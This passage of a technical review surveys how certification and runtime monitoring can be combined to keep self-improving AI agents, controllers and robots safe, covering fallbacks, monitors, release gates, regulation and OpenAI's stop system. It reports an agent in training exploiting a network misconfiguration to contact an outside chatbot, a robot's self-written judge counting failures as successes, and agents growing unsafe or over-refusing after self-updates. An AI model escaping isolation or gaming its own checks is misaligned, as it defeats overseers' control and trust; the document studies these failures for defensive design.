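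Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with returning to the initial program. They had GPT and Sonnet each write two revisions of each of 42 programs known to be unsafe. Both revisions failed in six cases for GPT and eight for Sonnet. Returning to the initial program restored safety in all 14 of these cases, while keeping the current program restored it in none.

The result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the current program was known to be unsafe and the initial one was known to be correct. The situation arose 14 times in 84 attempts by two capable models, and that frequency is more informative than the result.

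Another analysis used 432 recorded sets of candidates, each made up of a current program and two revisions. In 25 sets, no candidate passed the full test suite. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in 14 of those sets and one with other faults in the other 11, while the initial program was correct in all 25. Across all 432 sets, safety was 96.8% when the fallback was the current program and 100% when it was the initial program. All 14 unsafe cases came from three histories with Qwen as the editor, so they are weak evidence about how common the problem is.

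A better editor is less likely to leave the gate with no candidate that passes. In 198 longer histories, the gate detected every unsafe program once it was running all its tests, but unsafe programs remained in use for a total of 346 generations because no candidate passed. Qwen was the editor in 345 of those generations, Sonnet in one and GPT in none.

Repair also depends on which program the model edits. Three weaker models tried to repair the same 42 unsafe programs. When they edited the faulty program, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe after six generations, compared with one when they edited the initial program. Running the initial program in the meantime kept the system correct in every generation while the models continued to work on the faulty one.

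### Choosing a fallback, or pausing

The initial program was a good fallback because it did not rely on a shortcut, but other earlier programs were less dependable. In each of the 72 histories with a new rule, the researchers looked up the latest program that had passed the complete old test suite. Under the new rule, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 had other faults. A fallback must therefore also be checked under the new rule, even if it has a good record.

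Sometimes no stored program passes. In another 24 histories, the researchers introduced a requirement for receipts, and every existing program failed it, including the initial one. The only safe choice was to pause until the model wrote a program that passed. This took one generation in 23 histories and two in the other. In that history, a system that kept its current program ran unsafe code for one generation, and a system that paused did no work during that generation.

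Pausing caused little disruption here because repairs and tests were quick. If a gate required a proof that took 20 hours, the pause would last at least that long. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't pause at all.

These rules choose a program between generations and don't intervene while it runs, so an unsafe program can act freely until the next check. They are therefore not runtime assurance in the full sense. Zhang and colleagues also tested a guard that blocks unauthorized actions as the program attempts them. The table compares this guard with other rules over 288 histories of 12 generations, with no change in the permission rules. The savings are reductions in running costs relative to the initial program.

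| Rule | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tests for three generations, keep the current program if none passes | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| The same, with a guard on every action | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Return to a stored program that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| All tests from the first generation | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The guard prevented every unauthorized action, but 35 histories still ended with a program that failed to do permitted work. Full testing and checked fallbacks avoided both faults and still saved more than 43%. The least careful rule saved more, partly because some of its programs skipped necessary checks.

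The savings exclude the cost of testing. If each version handled its routine workload only once, testing would cost more than it saved. If each handled it 100 times, the total cost, including testing, would be about 65% of the initial program's with a checked fallback and 63% with full testing throughout. A system that replaces its versions very quickly may therefore never recover the cost of testing them.

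The experiment partly supports both sides. Certification against current conditions ended unsafe behaviour on the original suite whenever a good program was available, without giving up useful improvements. But the operators still needed a rule for what to do when no version passed. The favourable results also depend on the initial program being correct, people outside the system setting the permission rules, and the tests giving correct verdicts.

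### Safety lost in other agents

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents can become less safe through ordinary updates, even without an attacker. Its personal assistants could revise their instructions, memory and tools while doing harmless tasks, then faced tasks in which those revisions might be unsafe. One assistant had changed a tool so that it removed sensitive details only on request.

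The updated assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while identical assistants without updates failed none. These results exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged assistants would pass. Across all the tests tried during the search, the updated assistants failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). Returning to the initial version would remove only the failures that self-improvement had added, so these assistants, unlike the authorization programs, had no safe initial version to fall back on.

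*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety can decline even when an agent learns only from harmless experience. Adding examples of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse legitimate requests. A gate would have to test for both unsafe behaviour and unnecessary refusals. Pu and colleagues add that it should test the complete configuration that will run, including memory and tools.

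A better gate can prevent much of the loss. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated agent that must reach a goal without disturbing a plate of sushi. Four updates earned the same score in the same number of steps, but two of them moved the sushi. A gate that checks only scores and steps can't distinguish those two from the others. DoppelVet finds an alternative update with identical results, runs both and has a language model compare what the agent did.

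Each of 464 programs went through ten updates without monitoring or fallback. Under the ordinary gate, 30.4% became less safe at some point and 7.8% were still less safe at the end. With DoppelVet, two programs (0.43%) became less safe at some point, and none were less safe at the end. But if DoppelVet can't find a suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged, which helps only if the current version is safe. The full design therefore continues to monitor accepted updates, and after a violation it restores an earlier state and checks that state again.

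### When going back does not work

Restoring earlier software is harder for a robot, because its body and surroundings don't return to their earlier state. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran new versions of a simulated robot's skills through a series of checks. Once the versions were running, they added noise to the sensors, delayed the motors or altered the objects the robot had to handle. Returning to the previous version restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been about 52% without monitoring after activation.

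A fallback that fails one time in five is a poor substitute for a backup that engineers have proved safe. The tests also give no reason to expect the old version to cope with a disturbance it wasn't designed for, such as motors that respond late, which would affect the old software too.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot whose gripper is replaced. Behaviour that was safe with the old gripper may not be safe with the new one, and reverting to an earlier version of the software won't make it safe again. The robot has no certified version to run until it passes new tests with the new gripper.

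## Ways to combine certification and runtime assurance

A monitor with a simple backup could control a robot with a new gripper while the robot's software goes through new tests. Engineers could also use a proof to identify runtime checks they no longer need. They can combine certification and runtime assurance in at least four ways.

| Design | What engineers certify | When | What remains untrusted |
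|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and promotion | Each new version | While it runs under the monitor | The version, until its proof succeeds |
| Certified backup | A version that can bring the system out of danger | Before it becomes the backup | Every newer version |
| Certified region | A set of possible weights | Before the updates arrive | Any version outside the region |
| Fixed monitor | The monitor and its assumptions | The monitor once, its assumptions after every update | Every version |

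### Trial and promotion

A new version starts work at once under the monitor, while a verifier looks for a proof. If the proof succeeds, engineers relax the runtime checks. Sha and colleagues suggested something close to this in 1995. They expected a new component to need built-in safety checks and detailed monitoring, which might slow the system down, and they wanted engineers to be able to reduce these measures as the component's risk fell. They built and demonstrated the monitored trial, but did not specify how to establish that the risk had fallen. The use of a proof for this purpose is inferred from the separate parts, and they did not test it.

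Suppose a new version arrives every $T$ hours, and its proof takes $V$ hours from the moment it starts running. The share of time that the system spends on trial is then

$$\min\left(1,\frac{V}{T}\right).$$

With a 20-minute proof and an update every five hours, the share is about 7%. With a 20-hour proof, it is 100%, because the next version always arrives before the proof is finished. The trial is then permanent, so the system relies on ordinary runtime assurance.

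A trial can also last longer because the verifier runs out of time without finding a proof or a counterexample. Operators may then be tempted to accept an uneventful trial in place of a proof. Suppose the monitor has not had to override a version in $n$ independent and representative encounters. With 95% confidence, the chance $p$ of an override in any one encounter is at most the value for which $(1-p)^n=0.05$, or about $3/n$. Each version needs its own run of about 3,000 encounters without an override to support a limit of one in 1,000, and about three million to support one in a million.

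### The collision-avoidance network on trial

Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the ACAS Xu network. An aircraft could, for example, load the retrained version immediately and use two runtime checks. One would compare each advisory with the written rules and override any that breaks them. The other would simulate the paths of the aircraft and a nearby plane, and have a backup turn the aircraft if the two would pass within 1,500 feet of each other.

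On the ground, a verifier works through ten rules, which takes at most about 19 minutes. Suppose it proves nine and runs out of time on the tenth. Engineers can drop the runtime checks for those nine, since the network can't produce the outputs that the checks detect. They have to keep the check for the tenth, and they also have to keep the flight-path check because none of the proofs covers the aircraft's motion. To remove the flight-path check, they would need a proof about the network and the equations of motion together, which current tools can produce only for small controllers.

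Engineers gain very little by dropping the nine checks. Each is a simple comparison that would never have changed the network's advice, and keeping them protects the aircraft if the proof overlooked something such as a rounding error. The flight-path check takes more resources to run and sometimes causes unnecessary turns, so it is the one engineers would most like to remove, but removing it requires the hardest proof.

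If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, engineers can withdraw the network or keep it on trial with an extra check for that kind of encounter. Keeping it on trial might be reasonable if the old version has a worse fault. Otherwise, the aircraft might as well wait on the ground, since the proof takes only 19 minutes.

### A certified version as the new backup

A backup that never changes can become less capable than the component it protects, as when a car learns to drive on ice but its backup controller can't. Engineers could prevent this by certifying a recent version and making it the backup. Even a proof that arrives four versions late would be useful, because the certified version could still be far more capable than the original backup.

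A version needs a recoverable region of its own to serve as a backup. This role requires a stronger proof than the ones Katz and colleagues obtained, which covered a network's advisories but not the aircraft's motion.

Replacing the old backup outright can also make the system less safe. Let the old backup $\beta_1$ have the recoverable region $R_1$, and the new one $\beta_2$ the region $R_2$. Some states in $R_1$ may lie outside $R_2$, and a system in one of them would lose its way out. Engineers can avoid this by keeping both and using

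$$\beta(s)=\begin{cases}\beta_1(s)&\text{if } s\in R_1,\\ \beta_2(s)&\text{if } s\in R_2 \text{ but } s\notin R_1.\end{cases}$$

The old backup leads from any state in $R_1$ to another state in $R_1$, and the new backup leads from any other state in $R_2$ to another state in $R_2$. The combined region $R_1\cup R_2$ therefore meets the same two conditions as each region alone, and adding a certified backup never shrinks the combined region.

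Suppose the rover's old backup is to brake, which at top speed requires a distance of at least 0.41 metres from an obstacle. A new backup, swerving left, requires only 0.31 metres, but the ground on that side must be clear. If engineers keep both, the monitor can let the rover get as close as 0.31 metres when the left side is clear and require 0.41 metres otherwise. If they replaced braking with swerving, the rover would have no escape in a narrow corridor.

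The case for this design is deduced from the Simplex proof. Researchers have built related designs. Mehmood and colleagues' black-box design constantly renews its fallback, which is a plan rather than a whole version. The self-rewriting authorization agents could fall back on an earlier program, but only between generations and without a proof.

A backup taken from the system's own history may also share its faults. If a poisoned benchmark led an early version to skip certificate checks, the current version and its backup may both skip them too. The proof rules this out only if its specification covers certificate checks. The original, independently written backup is therefore worth keeping as a last resort.

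### Free updates inside a certified region

Checking whether a new version lies inside a certified region takes almost no time, so updates that stay inside could run without a monitor for the certified property. Updates that leave the region could run under the monitor until a verifier certifies a new one.

Elmecker-Plakolm et al. and Anisimov et al. have each built the certified half of this design. When an update leaves the region, both methods move it back to the edge. The combined design, which is inferred from its parts, would let the update leave. In the earlier two-node example, the output must not exceed 12. The existing methods reset a first weight of −2.6 to −2.4, while the combined design keeps the weight at −2.6 and has the monitor cap the output at 12. The cap changes the output only for inputs below about −4.6, so the system keeps the full benefit of the update for all other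 inputs.

This design works only if the region and the monitor enforce the same property. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify an average error, which wouldn't justify switching off a monitor that checks every output. Anisimov and colleagues' guarantee fits the design better because it covers every listed state. Changed code would always have to run under the monitor.

The savings are also smaller than they might appear, because operators still have to install the monitor and backup for updates that leave the region. If most updates stay inside, the backup will rarely be used, so operators will need regular drills to check whether it still works.

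### A fixed monitor with changing assumptions

In the remaining design, engineers verify the monitor once and never certify the advanced component. The Simplex proof holds for any weights, but updates still need checking because they can change more than the weights. Suppose the rover's monitor converts a speed command of 1 to 0.8 metres per second and allows 0.20 metres for braking. If an update rescales the commands so that 1 means 1.0 metre per second, the rover needs 0.31 metres to stop. The monitor's proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the rover because it assumes the old scale.

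Picardi and colleagues propose building monitors from the assumptions in a safety case. For instance, if developers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. In another of their examples, an object classifier is 87% accurate and encounters a certain kind of object once every ten hours. If that accuracy applies equally to these objects, the classifier gets one wrong about every 77 hours. If it starts to encounter them every hour, it gets one wrong about every 7.7 hours, even though the network and its accuracy haven't changed. A monitor that counts these encounters would detect the increase.

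When such a monitor raises an alarm, people decide whether to restrict where the system operates or to retrain the network and redo the affected parts of its safety case. Picardi and colleagues have not built this process, and they say they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a network after incremental training.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers a way to update the monitor's model of the world without losing the safety guarantee. Every change to the model must come with a new proof that the important safety properties still hold. The method also allows several possible models at once, and the system must stay safe under every model that observations have not ruled out.

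For example, engineers might not know whether the rover's brakes slow it at 1.6 or only 1.0 metre per second squared. To be safe in either case, the monitor would have to keep the rover 0.53 metres from obstacles at top speed. Once the rover had braked at well above 1.0, the monitor could discard the pessimistic model and reduce the distance to 0.41 metres. The safety layer becomes less cautious because it has better information, and each of its limits has a proof.

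### Falsifiable release gates

Antahkarana, a program that runs AI agents and controls what they may do, combines a fixed runtime layer with a gate for every release (Soni, 2026, *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*). Before adding a capability, the developer writes automatic tests that the capability must pass. Each release must also pass all earlier tests and preserve a fixed set of rules, called standing invariants.

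The most important invariant is that an agent has only one way to act on the outside world. A component called the control ring examines each proposed action and issues a single-use token if it approves. The components that carry out actions do nothing without a matching token.

Soni built the system through six gates, in an order meant to make each step safe for the next:

| Gate | Requirement | Reported result |
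|---|---|---|
| G7 | Reconstruct any past decision from the records | Exact replay of past decisions |
| G8 | Malicious instructions never cause a real action | 432 of 432 attacks blocked |
| G9 | Learn from feedback without loosening the rules | Missed detections fell from 50–67% to zero on three sets of data, without false alarms |
| G10 | Stop any agent within one cycle | No actions after a stop command |
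| G11 | Keep customers' data separate | Reading another customer's data failed |
| G12 | No action bypasses the control ring, even when the system changes its own policy | No bypass in any of 291 states |

For the last gate, Soni wrote a simplified model of the tokens, the control ring and the stop commands. A checker examined all 291 states the model can reach and found no way to bypass the ring. To show that the checker could detect faults, Soni also gave it three deliberately broken models. It found a bypass in four steps, a reused token in five, and an action after a stop command in eight.

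The system may change its own policy only by editing rules such as thresholds and blocked categories, and it has no way to specify changes to the tests used to evaluate it. If a change makes the policy stricter and passes the tests, it takes effect automatically, while any loosening needs a person's approval. In the demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies people from 0.80 to 0.59. Because only stricter changes are automatic, the system could become so strict over many updates that it refuses useful work, unless people keep reviewing it.

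Soni then followed the system through six further releases, which added memory, tools, cooperating agents and a more general form of self-improvement. The original six invariants held unchanged throughout, and the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. One release added three features without needing any new invariant. The others added 26 invariants, bringing the total to 32. One of these requires that deleting a fact from memory also deletes whatever the system derived from it. A monitor that engineers had verified once and never updated would have missed the new dangers.

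The proof is narrow. Soni reports that all six original invariants held, but describes the exhaustive check and the broken models for only three of them. The check covers a small model of the system, not its full code, and leaves out the learned component that scores each action's risk. If that component gives a harmful action a low score, the ring will issue a token without violating any invariant. Soni also acknowledges having written both the system and its tests, and outside reviewers have not yet reported results.

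### Safeguards that stay fixed while a robot changes

The October 2026 review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* looked at how robots that learn from practice can stay safe. One system it describes, ENPIRE, lets coding agents rewrite a robot's training software. The agents can use but not modify ENPIRE's safety, reset and verification services, which people helped build at the start.

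This protects the safeguards from tampering, but they can still go out of date. The review notes that a guard is valid only for the controller, command scale and reset routine it was tested with. It found that researchers had tested existing gates and monitors only in narrow settings. Rechecking them as a robot revises itself over several generations remains an open problem. The review recommends recording which component versions each check covered, and marking the check as outdated when any of those components changes.

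Allowing the robot to update its own safeguards is risky too. In one run of SEAR, a simulation study of robots that explore on their own, the robot saved a program for judging whether an attempt had succeeded. Of the 699 later attempts that the program counted as successes, 91% were failures. That run's final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two similar runs without the program. The review concludes that whoever tests a new judge needs evidence the robot can't rewrite, such as separate physical trials.

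A gate can also be so strict that it hinders learning. In a synthetic pushing task by Ma and Wu (2026), a gate with a very cautious statistical test accepted no updates, while one with a sharper test accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, a robot learned better when it adopted every update than when it used either gate. These results favour combining certification with runtime assurance, since operators can use a more lenient gate if a monitor limits the harm from a bad update.

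Under the review, a version would therefore advance in stages, from software tests to physical trials within declared limits, with a monitor and a way to stop the robot. Those limits have to be in place before the trial begins, because restoring the earlier software won't undo physical damage.

### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators of medical devices already use something like a certified region, based on documents and tests instead of proofs. Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment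 of their risks and benefits.

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires both certification and runtime measures for high-risk systems. If a provider substantially modifies such a system, it needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. Article 14 requires human oversight while the system is in use, including, where appropriate, a way to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

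Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not those that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also separates learned systems, which no longer change, from those that are still learning.

These approaches suit planned retraining much better than open-ended self-improvement, because a plan can cover fewer updates the more inventive they are. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a network on new data every month, keep its architecture and repeat the same tests. But the manufacturer could hardly describe in advance what an agent will do when it rewrites its own learning procedure.

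### Release reviews and a stop system at OpenAI

OpenAI has published an approach that combines release reviews with runtime controls for its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes three stages: research, deployment to staff, and deployment to customers. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

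During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Frontier models train without internet access, and the company has its strongest models test the barriers. Models that pass the first review leave isolation and can use the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before giving them this access, OpenAI tests whether they try to get around security restrictions, and it continues to monitor everything they produce. For external release, it adds safety evaluations and, for the most capable models, tests by outside organisations.

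This resembles trial and promotion, except that monitoring continues after a model is promoted. The reviews also rely on tests and arguments rather than proofs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

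OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system the company built to halt running models. The system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to decide to stop. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only 2.5 hours after that. A faster stop system would barely have shortened this incident. OpenAI now stops a job automatically, without waiting for a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

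Stopping works as a fallback during research because a training run can pause, but it is less satisfactory once a model works on a company's live systems.

Monitoring at this scale is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists wider monitoring of models' written reasoning among the company's new safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company is absorbing the cost instead of passing it on to customers. Simple rules take far less computation to enforce. Soni measured 0.021 milliseconds per request for Antahkarana's controls, or 0.008% of the time the model needed to answer. But a token check can only confirm that the ring approved an action, while a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may detect a harmful plan that no rule describes.

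A combined design has to cover the costs of both certification and runtime assurance. Those costs fall only if success in one layer lets operators scale back the other, and a company under financial pressure has a motive to do that too early. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said OpenAI's August slowdown looked genuine, but that its length and robustness would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

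### Faults that both layers share

Two layers protect a system much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses 1% of the faults that its specification covers, and that these misses are independent. Together they miss 0.01%. Now suppose that both use the same specification, and that it leaves out a fraction $q$ of all faults. If each layer misses a fraction $e$ of the rest, the share that gets past both is

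$$q+(1-q)e^2.$$

If the specification leaves out only 0.5% of faults, the share rises about 50-fold, from 0.01% to about 0.51%. Almost all of that comes from faults the shared specification omits, so a better verifier or a faster monitor would barely reduce it.

The rule about oncoming aircraft has a gap of this kind, because it doesn't cover intruders closer than 1,500 feet. If an intruder is 1,400 feet away and the network outputs "clear of conflict", the proof of the rule still holds, and a monitor that enforces the same rule does nothing. A certified backup wouldn't help either, because the monitor wouldn't switch to it.

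Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the two layers different specifications. In the trial described above, the verifier checks the network's advisories, and the monitor also checks the distance between the flight paths. The second check covers an intruder at 1,400 feet, even though nobody wrote a rule about that distance. This goes further than Sha and colleagues' analytic redundancy because the two layers need different requirements, preferably written by different people.

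Different specifications can still depend on the same information. If a faulty sensor places the intruder a mile farther away than it is, both the network and the flight-path check will use the wrong position. The monitor needs its own sensor to detect the error, and engineers can't add one just by updating the software.
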